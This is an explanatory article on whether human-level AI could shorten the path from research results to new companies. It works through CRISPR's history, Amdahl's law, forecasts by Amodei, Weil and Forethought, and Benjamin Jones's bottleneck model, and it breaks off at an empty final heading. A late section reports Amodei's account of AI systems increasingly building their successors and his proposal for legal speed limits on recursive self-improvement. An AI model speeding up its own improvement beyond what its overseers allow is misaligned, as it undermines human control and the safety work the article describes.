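# Could AI shorten the path from human-level research to scientific breakthroughs and new companies?

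## What lies between a research result and a working company?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) developers and commentators argue that an AI as good as the best human scientists could make breakthroughs, turn them into products and build companies around them with little human input. They think decades of progress would then fit into a few years. The claim spans science, engineering, regulation and business, which people usually study separately. Judging it requires some idea of the steps from a discovery to a working company, how long each has taken, and why.

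### Six stages

The path divides fairly naturally into six stages, though the boundaries are a convention and real projects often straddle them.

| Stage | Work it needs | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research result | Posing a question, running an experiment or calculation, writing up the finding | University groups, research institutes, company laboratories |
| 2. Validation | Repeating the experiment, checking the proof, testing whether the effect holds in the setting that matters | The original team, rival groups, reviewers |
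| 3. Working prototype | Engineering a device, program or treatment that does the job under controlled conditions | Engineers, applied scientists, start-ups |
| 4. Product that may legally be sold and can be manufactured | Safety tests or clinical trials, an application to a regulator, a process that makes the same thing every time | Companies, hospitals that run trials, manufacturers, regulators |
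| 5. Firm that sells it at scale | Raising money, hiring, building capacity, setting prices, finding and serving customers | Founders, managers and investors, or an established company that licenses the product |
| 6. Diffusion | Learning to use the product, paying for it, reorganising work around it | Customers, insurers, governments |

Engineers have an older scale for the first part of this path. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* run from 1 to 9, and a technology leaves level 1 when the underlying research appears in a peer-reviewed publication. The US Government Accountability Office's *Technology Readiness Levels* places laboratory demonstrations at around level 4 and defines level 9 as technology that is part of a product and has operated successfully in its intended setting. Canada's innovation department, ISED, describes the levels as stages of "pre-commercial development".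 The scale stops at about the point where selling has to start, so it does not cover stages five and six.

The hardest stages vary considerably by field. Bookkeeping software needs no clinical trial and is manufactured by copying files, so stage four may take weeks. A theorem may never need to go past stage two. A medicine has to go through every stage and be validated twice. Researchers first check that the finding is true, and then in stage four a trial has to establish that the product works and is safe enough to sell.

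### CRISPR, from 1987 to 2026

Gene editing with CRISPR has gone through all six stages in under forty years. CRISPR stands for "clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats", which are short stretches of DNA that recur in the genomes of many bacteria, separated by other short sequences called spacers.

The repeats were first reported as a by-product of work on a single gene in the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which Ishino, Shinagawa and colleagues (1987) sequenced in *Nucleotide sequence of the iap gene, responsible for alkaline phosphatase isozyme conversion*. Their abstract covers the gene and its protein but does not mention the repeats. The repeats were 29 base pairs long (a base pair is one "letter" of DNA) and lay outside the coding part of the genome. According to the review *From Origin to the Present*, they attracted little interest at the time.

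In the early 1990s Francisco Mojica, then a doctoral student in Spain, came across similar repeats in a microbe that tolerates very salty water. He searched the older literature by hand, as was then normal, and so found the Japanese paper, according to *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology*. The repeats got their present name only around 2002. In 2005 Mojica and his colleagues reported that spacers matched the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, and inferred that the system was a form of immunity. Alexander Bolotin's team described the gene for the protein that now has the name Cas9 in the same year, according to a review titled *CRISPR*. The experimental test came in 2007, when Rodolphe Barrangou and colleagues altered the CRISPR region of a bacterium and found that its resistance to particular viruses changed too, as *CRISPR-Cas gene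 editing technology and its application prospect in medicinal plants* recounts. Twenty years had passed since the first report, and for much of that time very few people were looking. (Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, has used CRISPR as an example of a discovery that could have come sooner.)

All of this was bacterial biology. CRISPR gene editing began with *A programmable dual-RNA-guided DNA endonuclease in adaptive bacterial immunity*, which Martin Jinek, Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues published online on 28 June 2012. They showed that two RNA molecules together direct Cas9 to a matching stretch of DNA, which it then cuts, and that a single engineered RNA could replace both. Changing the guide sequence in that RNA therefore changes where Cas9 cuts. The team noted that this could be used for genome editing, but had not yet shown this in a human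 cell.

That validation took seven months. *RNA-programmed genome editing in human cells* (Jinek, East and colleagues, January 2013) reported that Cas9 and a guide RNA could cut human DNA at the intended site. It also found that the supply of guide RNA, or its assembly into Cas9, limited how much Cas9 cut. Removing that limit is an engineering problem, a small sign that stage two overlaps with stage three.

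Doudna co-founded Caribou Biosciences in 2011, before the editing paper appeared. Editas Medicine and CRISPR Therapeutics, which Charpentier co-founded, followed in 2013. Barrangou co-founded Intellia Therapeutics in 2014. None of these companies had an approved medicine to sell until years later. Founding a company can therefore come a decade before reaching stage five.

The first approved CRISPR therapy was Casgevy, which CRISPR Therapeutics developed with Vertex Pharmaceuticals, an established Boston company that already sold drugs for cystic fibrosis. It treats two inherited blood disorders: sickle cell disease, in which misshapen red cells block blood vessels and cause severe pain, and a form of beta-thalassemia in which patients depend on transfusions. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, authorised it on 16 November 2023 (AABB, 2023), and US approval followed on 8 December (AABB,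 2023).

The first approval came a little over eleven years after the 2012 paper and almost thirty-six years after researchers first saw the repeats.

Stages five and six are still under way. Vertex (2026) reported Casgevy sales of $99 million for the third quarter of 2026, up from $17 million in the same quarter of 2025. In May 2026, CRISPR Therapeutics (2026) estimated that more than 60,000 patients aged 12 and over were eligible in the countries that had approved the therapy. By November, it reported that more than 750 people worldwide had started treatment. These are the companies' own counts, and the number who had started treatment includes some younger children, but they imply that roughly one eligible patient in eighty had begun three years after approval. Some of the delay comes from payers. Germany, for instance, agreed to reimburse the treatment only in May 2026. The treatment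 also takes a long time to deliver to each person. During 2025, according to CRISPR Therapeutics, 147 people had their first cell collection and 64 received an infusion.

### Hours of work and years on the calendar

Those thirty-six years are calendar time, the time that passes between the start of a task and its end. Work is the total number of hours that people or machines spend on the task, and it can be more or less than the calendar time. A hundred people can do a hundred years of work in a single year. A year can also pass with little work done, because nobody has taken up the problem, as with the repeats for much of the 1990s, or because everybody is waiting for something to happen.

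The US trial evidence for Casgevy, a sickle cell treatment, shows how testing a therapy can require waiting. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the treatment counted as a success if a patient went at least 12 consecutive months without a severe pain crisis during 24 months of follow-up. More doctors or faster statisticians would not shorten those 12 months. At the time of approval, 44 patients had received the treatment, but only 31 had been followed long enough for the main analysis, and 29 of those met the goal. The British regulator was in a similar position a few weeks earlier, according to AABB, with 45 sickle cell patients in the trial and 29 followed long enough to evaluate.

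The same trial also shows how much time parallel work saves. If the doctors had followed their 44 patients one after another, for 24 months each, the observation alone would have taken 88 years. They could follow the patients in parallel because no patient's outcome depended on another's. But the steps in each patient's treatment must happen in order, because each needs the result of the one before. Staff collect the patient's blood stem cells, a laboratory edits them, the patient undergoes high-dose chemotherapy to clear the bone marrow, and staff then return the edited cells to the patient.

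Most projects mix steps that must happen in order with steps that can happen at the same time. Project managers call the longest chain of steps that must wait for one another the "critical path", and this chain sets the finishing date. Suppose a company builds a factory in three years while a trial of its product runs for four. Both are finished after four years. Building the factory ten times as fast would not change that, because the factory is not on the critical path.

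Something similar holds for stages in series, where a speed-up does help but by less than one might expect. "Speed-up" here means the factor by which calendar time falls. Take a path with two stages, research and then development, of five years each:

- At the original pace the path takes 5 + 5 = 10 years.
- With research ten times as fast it takes 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 years, and the speed-up of the whole path is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8.
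- With research that takes no time at all it takes 5 years, a speed-up of 2.

If research takes *R* years, everything after it takes *D* years, and research becomes *s* times as fast, then the whole path becomes (*R* + *D*) / (*R*/*s* + *D*) times as fast. Computer scientists call this relation Amdahl's law. However large *s* becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed (*R* + *D*) / *D*. The work after research is then a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process however fast the others run. The speed-up depends heavily on research's share of the original time. On a ten-year path, making research ten times as fast makes the whole path about 5.3 times as fast if research took nine of those years, but only about 1.1 times as fast if it took one.

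The CRISPR dates can go into the same formula, though events could have moved at a different pace. About 24.5 years passed between the first report of the repeats and the editing paper, and about 11.4 more passed before the first approval. Cutting only the first period to a tenth would reduce the total from roughly 36 years to roughly 14, a speed-up of 2.6.

These figures can change, because the later stages can also speed up or slow down. In July 2026 the FDA approved Casgevy for children as young as two. According to CRISPR Therapeutics, the approval came 53 days after the filing, under a priority review scheme. But the 53 days cover only the review. Before filing, the companies had to treat and observe children in trials, which a faster review does not shorten.

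### AI systems and "human-level research"

Several kinds of AI system might do some of the work in the six stages. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. It is the best-known example of general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps without instruction at each one. For example, it may search the web, write and run a program, read the error message and try again. A research agent is an AI agent that does some part of science, such as proposing hypotheses, planning experiments, analysing results or writing them up. It can do only what can be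 done on a computer, unless someone connects it to laboratory equipment or acts on its instructions.

The phrase "human-level research" is harder to pin down, because people use it for at least three different abilities.

The most modest is a score that matches or beats that of human experts on a test of difficult questions written by specialists. Such tests measure knowledge and reasoning on problems that someone has already formulated, usually with known answers.

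In a more demanding sense, human-level research means completing projects that a person assigns. The person sets the aim, such as finding out which molecules Cas9 needs to cut DNA, and the system works out the steps, does the analysis and delivers a result that a competent researcher would accept. Nobody knows the answer beforehand, but a person has already decided that the question is worth asking, and a person usually decides when the work is good enough or when to drop it.

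The third sense is choosing and pursuing one's own questions, as Mojica did. He found the repeats while studying how the microbe lives in salt water, and he had no particular reason to think they mattered. He studied them for more than ten years before he could say what they were probably for. Being able to answer every exam question of 1993 would not have been enough to lead a student to pick them out. A capable assistant could have compared the spacers with virus DNA at any time after the sequences existed, if someone had thought to ask.

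A system could have the first ability without the second, or the second without the third, so a claim that AI has reached the level of human researchers means little unless the speaker says which ability they mean, and in particular whether it includes choosing the question. Even the third ability mainly covers stages one and two. Running a trial, getting a licence and persuading a hospital to buy are other kinds of work, which a leading scientist may never have done.

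## Why might AI make that path much shorter?

People do nearly all the work on the path from discovery to company today. The case for a much shorter path is that expert thinking sets the pace at most of its stages, and that computers may soon supply expert thinking in bulk. Those who make this case usually defend some parts of it and take others for granted, so it helps to write the steps out:

1. *Developers can copy an AI with expert ability millions of times and run every copy faster than a person works.* This mainly concerns research and validation, stages one and two. It requires enough chips and electricity, and enough separate problems to work on, since a million copies with the same idea are worth about as much as one. If the copies are to replace leading scientists, their ability must also include choosing the question. (Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, doubts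 that current methods lead there.)
2. *The AI can direct experiments as well as analyse data.* This concerns stages one to three. It requires equipment that the AI can control, or people who will follow its instructions. It also requires that better-chosen experiments save a lot of time, because each experiment still lasts as long as the cells take to grow.
3. *The same ability covers product design, sales and management.* This concerns stages three to five. Skill at problems with checkable answers has to carry over to work where a decision may take years to prove right or wrong.
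4. *So the path needs people for very little, and takes far less time.* This is the conclusion, and it follows only if the work left to people takes little calendar time. Ten hours of a regulator's attention can hold up a product for months if the regulator has a queue.

None of the premises concerns stage six, where customers decide how fast to change what they do.

### Amodei's forecast for biology

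Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who started out as a biologist, gives the fullest version of this argument. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) leaves aside when "powerful AI" might arrive and asks what would happen in the five to ten years afterwards. He defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can do anything a person can do remotely, such as ordering materials, directing experiments or giving people instructions, and does it more skilfully than the most capable humans. It works on a task by itself for days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, which can work separately or together. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly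 10 to 100 times human speed, except where it has to wait for the physical world or for slower software. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The definition grants the first premise outright and much of the second. What remains open is how much all this intelligence would achieve, and here Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. In the same way, he asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task gains from being done more cleverly, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. He names five things:

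- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however clever they are.
- Constraints from humans. These include laws, the duty not to harm people, and the habits of citizens and governments. Rules on clinical trials are one of his examples.
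- Physical laws, such as the speed of light.

He expects the first four to limit AI heavily at first, then gradually loosen as AI finds ways around them. For example, an AI might invent a cell-culture test that replaces a slow animal experiment, or help build the instrument that collects the missing data.

His estimate for biology rests on a small class of discoveries that provide broad tools for measuring living systems or intervening in them precisely, such as CRISPR, new kinds of microscopy and cheap genome sequencing. He thinks about one of these discoveries is made each year, and that together they account for more than half of all progress in biology. He argues that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as frequent, for three reasons.

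Very few researchers make these discoveries, and the same people often make several. Amodei takes this as a sign of skill rather than luck, and AI would multiply skill. But the pattern could also arise because an early success brings a scientist the money, equipment and students that make the next success more likely.

Many of the discoveries could also have come years earlier. His example is CRISPR, and the dates partly support him, since seven years passed between the finding that spacers match viral DNA and the paper on programmable cutting. But the repeats did not stand out at first, so an AI would have needed either the judgement to pick them or enough laboratory capacity to follow up many other oddities too.

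His last reason is that successful projects often ran on little money or began as afterthoughts, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than resources. But small projects greatly outnumber large ones, so they would produce many of the successes even if money helped a lot. Genome sequencing, one of his examples, became cheap only after years of heavy spending.

Amodei adds that most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once. He concludes that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, though he calls this a guess. He bases it on his reading of the history of biology, his former field, and offers no measurements.

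The figure also depends on how much progress comes from major discoveries. If they account for half of it, and AI makes them ten times as frequent without speeding up the other half, progress runs at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times the old rate. Amodei gets the full factor of ten because he believes almost everything else in biology and medicine follows from the major discoveries.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Experiments and new hardware take time, and researchers need a certain number of rounds of work to learn things that nobody could have deduced. For example, a discovery that needs eight six-month mouse experiments in a row will take four years, no matter how many other projects run at the same time.

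Readers criticised Amodei's essay as both too optimistic and too cautious. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, accepted much of the essay but argued that human failings and legal and institutional limits will slow progress more than he expects. On the online forum LessWrong, one commenter who found him too cautious objected that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly above the best humans for a decade. Another doubted that anyone could be sure a bottleneck was unavoidable if AI could apply more intellectual labour to it than civilisation has ever spent on a single topic. Amodei had partly anticipated these objections in a footnote, where he wrote that AI would probably help to build better AI but that other factors would limit the effect on other areas of science. The disagreement is about how long those factors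 will limit progress, and no one has yet observed the kind of AI he defines working in biology for long enough to settle it.

### Other forecasts

Kevin Weil, who then led OpenAI's science division, suggested a smaller, fivefold speed-up. At a Cisco event in February 2026, he said that if AI could do the next 25 years of science in five, the world of 2030 would have "the technology and the science of 2050" (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*). He presented this as a hypothetical rather than a prediction. He also treated science and technology as arriving together, although a finding made in 2030 would still have to go through stages three to six.

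Weil's evidence was that OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 had helped solve several of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. In early 2026, Terence Tao, who checked solutions, called them "lowest hanging fruit" that could be solved with fairly standard techniques. By late November, however, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But a theorem can stop at stage two, so even a major proof is weak evidence about the technology of 2050.

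William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a broader forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. The number of human researchers grows by a few per cent a year. They estimate that the research effort AI systems could contribute grows hundreds of times faster, because developers keep adding chips and making their programs more efficient. This hardly matters while AI contributes a tiny share of research effort, but once its share is comparable to the human share, total effort starts to grow at roughly the same pace as AI effort.

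This argument is about the supply of research effort, whereas Amodei's is mostly about what would be scarce. A forecast needs both, because extra effort speeds up progress only as far as the slow steps allow. The economist Benjamin Jones has modelled how much a few slow tasks can hold back the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat industrial growth as a further process, in which AI and robots also take over physical work.

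### From discoveries to companies

Amodei's three reasons are all about discovery. In the same essay, he writes that he is less confident in AI's ability to produce economic growth and reduce inequality than in its ability to invent fundamental technologies, because economies involve more human constraints and complexity. His definition covers part of the third premise, since an AI that outdoes the best humans at any remote task could presumably draft a marketing plan or negotiate by video. But he assumes this ability, and nothing in his evidence about CRISPR or microscopes suggests that a system good at biology would also be good at business.

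OpenAI has treated the two as separate steps. In *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024), Rachel Metz of Bloomberg described five levels that the company had shown its staff in July 2024:

| Level | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Converse in ordinary language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve problems at a human level |
| 3 | Agents | Take actions for a user |
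| 4 | Innovators | Aid in invention |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of an organisation |

OpenAI placed itself on the first level of the scale at the time, close to the second. The fourth level is AI that can help to invent things, and the fifth is AI that can run a firm. This order implies that an AI could reach the fourth level and still be unable to run a firm. The scale does not explain how a system would get from the fourth level to the fifth.

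For AI to make the path much shorter, its skill would have to transfer between kinds of work with very different feedback. A proof checker shows immediately whether a proof is valid, and a developer can train a system on millions of such results. A company that enters the German market finds out only once, perhaps two years later, whether that was a good decision, and by then many other things have changed. Customers, lenders and regulators would also have to accept an AI as the party they deal with, or at least as the decision-maker. Competition could also limit the gains. If every supplier had an equally persuasive AI, hospitals would still have no more money to spend, so the average supplier would sell no more than before.

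Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he and other technology executives had a betting pool on the year the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear (Confino, 2024, *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?*). He said such a company would have been unimaginable without AI "and now will happen".

The investors and founders Confino interviewed mostly agreed, but they were thinking of a particular kind of company. Two venture capitalists, James Currier and Alex Gurevich, expected this to happen first in consumer software, because a small team can build a product once and then update it. A carmaker also needs procurement, factories and dealerships, and companies that buy software expect customer service and tighter security. Dan Sutera, a start-up founder, thought the one person would probably be a salesperson, since an AI could not close a deal with a major client. Vasant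 Dhar, a New York University professor who studies trust in AI, expected founders to handle the most important contracts themselves.

These opinions date from early 2024, before today's agents, and the doubts about selling may no longer hold. The point about the kind of company has held up better. Consumer software needs no laboratory and usually no licence, so its founder skips most of the first four stages. It also needed few people before language models existed. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. Even if someone has won Altman's bet, a one-person software company would not show that a new medicine could reach patients in the same way.

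### With people or without them

Altman's founder is still a person, and "needs people for very little" can mean two things. In the strong version, AI systems pose the question, run the laboratory, obtain the licence and manage the firm without any human involvement. In the weaker version, people still carry out physical and legal acts, such as drawing blood, signing a contract or answering to a regulator, but AI decides what they should do and in what order.

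Amodei describes something close to the weaker version, a "virtual biologist" that either controls laboratory robots or tells people which experiments to run, as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students. For a physical product, the strong version would also need robots that can do the remaining manual work and laws that let a firm operate with no human responsible for it.

The weaker version is easier to believe, but it is still limited by the number of people available to do the physical work. Suppose a million copies of an AI each need one experiment a day, and each experiment takes a technician an hour. That would require a million hours of lab work a day, or 125,000 technicians on eight-hour shifts. Better-chosen experiments would reduce the number, and robots could take over part of the work. Until they do, the number of technicians limits how fast research can go, and most of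 the copies have to wait. Legal acts have a similar limit. Signing a form takes seconds, but the law usually requires a signature to ensure that someone has read and judged the contents, and that person still needs as much time to read them as before.

Evidence for the weaker version therefore does not support the stronger one. If ten technicians directed by AI did the work of fifty, the result would be remarkable, but the laboratory would still need those ten technicians.

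### Amodei's position in late 2026

Amodei has kept his forecast and, if anything, worded it more boldly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and greatly accelerate economic growth. In 2024 he counted the years from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. He now counts from the present. He also forecasts cures, which have to get through stages three and four, although he had already argued in 2024 that better drugs would make clinical trials quicker.

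In July 2026 he told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He attributed this to the limits of current systems, researchers' ability to use them, and the infrastructure around research. He was also not certain that the "country of geniuses" would arrive. In February 2026 he gave it a 90% chance of arriving within ten years, according to cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*.

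Amodei's view of how fast AI itself should improve has changed more. He wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. This is a developer's account of its own industry. It is compatible with his 2024 footnote, in which he allowed for rapid progress in AI and doubted only how much this would speed up everything else. But he now wants companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that safety work can keep up.

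In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejects a halt, partly because of the benefits he expects. In his September essay, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If governments and companies took his advice, the first premise would come true somewhat later.

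## How much can research speed up if some steps stay slow?

If the AI that Amodei describes arrives, it would finish some steps of research almost instantly, but others would take about as long as they do now, and those slow steps would largely determine how much research speeds up overall. Amodei lists what could hold such an AI back but does not calculate the combined effect. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), uses a model to calculate it. The estimated speedup ranges from less than twofold to more than 200-fold, depending mainly on how many research tasks the AI can take over.

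### Amdahl's law inside a project

Amdahl's law applies to the steps within a research project as well as to whole stages. The maximum speedup is 1 divided by the share of the original time spent on steps that stay slow. The law is based on Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time.

If a biology project needs 60 days of desk work and 40 days of growing cells and measuring them, speeding up only the desk work can make the whole project at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast. An AI that does the desk work ten times as fast cuts the project from 100 days to 46. Making that AI another hundred times faster would save less than six more days, while halving the laboratory time would save 20.

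The law is limited because it assumes the project's plan stays fixed. A laboratory that no longer has to pay for data analysis can spend the money on, say, technicians and incubators for more experiments. Jones's model allows for this shift in spending.

### Research as a set of tasks

Jones divides research into many tasks that all contribute to some result people care about. His production function, the formula that links what goes into research to what comes out, is

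Ż = ζ Z^φ [ ∫ r(j)^θ dj ]^(1/θ), with θ below zero.

The symbols mean the following:

- Z is the outcome that researchers want to improve, such as survival with a heart condition or the productivity of a factory. Ż, with a dot, is how fast it improves.
- j labels the tasks. It runs from 0 to 1, so the stretch from 0 to 0.25 is a quarter of all tasks.
- r(j) is how much of task j gets done, and the integral sign ∫ adds up over all the tasks.
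- θ (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks, that is, how badly a shortfall in one task hurts the whole.
- φ (phi) sets whether past progress makes further progress easier (above zero) or harder (below zero).
- ζ (zeta) is a constant that fixes the scale.

The part in square brackets is a kind of average, and θ determines which kind. If there are only two equally important tasks, and a laboratory scores 1 on one and 9 on the other, θ = 1 gives the ordinary average, 5. As θ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, 3. With θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, 1.8, and as θ falls without limit it approaches the lower score, 1. If the 9 becomes infinite, so do the ordinary average and the geometric mean, but the harmonic mean rises only to 2 because the score of 1 limits it. Jones (2026) said that "bottlenecks kill infinities" in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal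 Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

Either people or machines can do a task. People can do all of them, and Jones assumes for simplicity that they are equally productive at each, so *l* units of labour on a task produce H × *l*. Machines can do only a share γ (gamma) of the tasks, the automation share. For those tasks, *x* units of machinery produce m(j) × *x*, where m(j) is the machine's productivity at that particular task. "Machines" here include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. M is the average of all the m(j), again of a kind that leans towards the low values:

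M = [ (1/γ) ∫ m(j)^(θ/(1−θ)) dj ]^((1−θ)/θ), added up over the machine tasks only.

A laboratory with a fixed budget D divides it between machines and people so as to make the fastest progress. It uses a machine only where the machine is cheaper for the same output. Jones shows that the best division gives

Ż = ζ Z^φ D / [ γ(μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b ]^(1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1).

Here w is a researcher's wage and μ (mu) is the price of a unit of machinery. A unit of work costs w/H when people do it and μ/M when machines do it, and the whole denominator is the price of a unit of progress. When θ = −1, b is one half, which makes the examples fairly easy to work through.

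### Infinitely good machines

Labour accounts for about two thirds of research and development spending in official statistics for the United States and other rich countries, so Jones assigns the remaining third to machines. Suppose that machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, and that θ = −1.

When the laboratory divides its money optimally, the two terms in the square brackets are in the same proportion as its spending on machines and people, so the machine term is a third of the total. If the machines become infinitely productive, that term falls to zero and the bracket shrinks to 2/3 of its old size. The cost of progress then falls to (2/3)² = 4/9 of its old level, and research progresses 9/4 = 2.25 times as fast.

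Amdahl's law would give a gain of 1.5, and so does the model if the laboratory keeps paying the same number of people. The model's full gain of 2.25 includes another factor of 1.5 because the laboratory spends the freed third of its budget on hiring 50% more people. Jones treats wages as fixed because research is only about 3% of the economy. But if every laboratory in a field tried to hire 50% more specialists at once, wages would rise or there would be too few specialists, and the gain would be somewhere between 1.5 and 2.25.

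Even this overstates AI's potential effect, because the non-labour third of spending also pays for buildings, chemicals and particle detectors. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks, the perfected part accounts for a sixth, and the limit is 1/(5/6)² = 1.44.

Jones also considers the opposite case, in which machines take over every human task but are on average no better than today's machines. If machines did half the tasks to start with, research again speeds up by a factor of 2.25. His figures imply that a machine in this example does a task for a quarter of the cost of a person, so replacing all the people helps only moderately.

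Large speedups are possible only when AI both improves and spreads to new tasks. Let ρ be the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do after AI spreads. With infinitely good machines, only these remaining tasks cost anything, and the limit on the speedup is a factor of 1/(2ρ/3)². If AI takes over 25% of human tasks, ρ is 0.75 and the limit is 4. If it takes over 90%, ρ is 0.1 and the limit is 225.

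The same expression shows what a tenfold speed-up requires. Setting 1/(2ρ/3)² = 10 gives 2ρ/3 = 1/√10, or about 0.316, so ρ is about 0.47. People can therefore keep at most 47% of their present tasks, and AI has to take over at least about 53%, however capable it is. The closer AI's share is to that minimum, the more productive it has to be. Jones estimates that machines must become about a hundred times as productive if they take over 60% of human tasks, but only about ten times if they take over 80%. He therefore thinks the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them.

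The numbers shift a good deal with θ. Putting other values into Jones's formula, with machines still at a third of spending and infinitely good at whatever they do, gives these limits:

| θ | AI takes over no new tasks | 25% of human tasks | 90% of human tasks | Share of human tasks needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 3,375 | 30% |
| −1 | 2.25 | 4 | 225 | 53% |
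| −2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 58 | 68% |
| No lower limit | 1.5 | 2 | 15 | 85% |

All these figures describe progress for a given research budget, which does not translate directly into calendar time. The model assumes that a laboratory can get twice as much of any task done by paying twice as much, but the Casgevy trial had to follow each patient for 12 months, however much was spent. The model is therefore probably too optimistic about research with long waits. It also holds the budget fixed, but governments and companies might well spend more on research if AI made it more rewarding.

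### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The most direct evidence on θ comes from Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who in 2019 estimated this type of production function separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. According to Jones, θ appeared to be below zero in all of them and was about −1 in the median field.

But they estimated it by comparing research done with different people, not with better or worse machines. Jones acknowledges this and argues that the same principles apply. Still, weak colleagues and poor machines may not hurt a project equally. A strong colleague can redo a weak colleague's analysis over a weekend, but if cells take three weeks to grow, nobody can regrow them that fast. But a laboratory can buy a second microscope far more easily than it can find another researcher like Mojica. So θ for machines could lie on either side of −1, and the table shows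 how much that matters.

For research on AI itself, even an estimate of this sort may not exist. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI as saying it knew of no good estimate of how far researchers' insight can replace experiments on computer chips.

Jones adds some indirect arguments. In many projects one failed part ruins the whole, which would be impossible if θ were well above zero. He also points to tasks that machines have already improved enormously. His computer takes about a minute to do the calculations for a large statistical analysis, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet he sees no comparable jump in how fast economists come to understand the economy. Telescopes and microscopes improved human eyesight almost without limit, yet astronomers still struggle with dark matter.

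These examples make strong bottlenecks plausible, but they don't narrow down the value of θ much. Even with θ = 0, where there is no ceiling on the speed-up, making a task a million times better only doubles progress if that task carries 5% of the weight. Jones replies, in effect, that data analysis is a large share of what economists do, and at a weight of 30% the same improvement would have sped up economics about sixtyfold, which people would presumably have noticed. A twofold or threefold speed-up would be harder to spot because, as Jones admitted in his talk, it is hard to know how to measure progress in economics.

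In a published comment on the paper, Bronwyn Hall (2025) discusses particle physics, where computers transformed some central tasks. According to Jones, she points out that people still do a high share of the important work, partly because new tools can create new tasks for people. When a detector records a billion collisions, for example, someone has to decide which ones to keep. If AI also creates new tasks for people, the human share of the work could fall more slowly than a list of today's tasks would suggest.

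### Why the answer differs between fields

How much AI speeds up research depends on how broadly one defines the outcome Z, so a claimed speed-up means little without that definition. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins, sped up progress enormously if Z is knowledge of those shapes. But a protein's shape is only one of many inputs to the discovery of new cancer drugs, and Jones does not expect AlphaFold to make that discovery ten times as fast.

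Fields also differ in how much of the work is thinking. Jones expects very large gains where nearly all of the work is thinking, as in pure mathematics or software design, and possibly modest ones in drug development or particle physics, where experiments take up a large share. He describes how someone could get a number for a particular field but does not give one himself.

Researchers would first choose an outcome and list the tasks that lead to it. They would then compare AI and people on each task by output per dollar. If an AI solves a type of problem for $2 and a person charges $200, the AI has a hundredfold advantage on that task. The share of tasks where the AI is ahead gives γ, and a suitable average of its advantages shows how good it is at them. To find θ, researchers would vary the effort put into each task and measure how the outcome changes. Jones offers PaperBench as a model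 for the first steps. It is a test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, with the work split into 8,316 pieces that can be graded separately.

Most AI tests report the percentage of questions answered correctly, which is an ordinary average (θ = 1). That suits an exam, where 98% is an excellent mark. But a rocket missing 2% of its critical parts does not reach orbit, and in that kind of work an AI with a high average score can still produce very little useful output. Unless the AI can reliably check itself, finding its errors becomes another task for humans.

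### The novelty bottleneck

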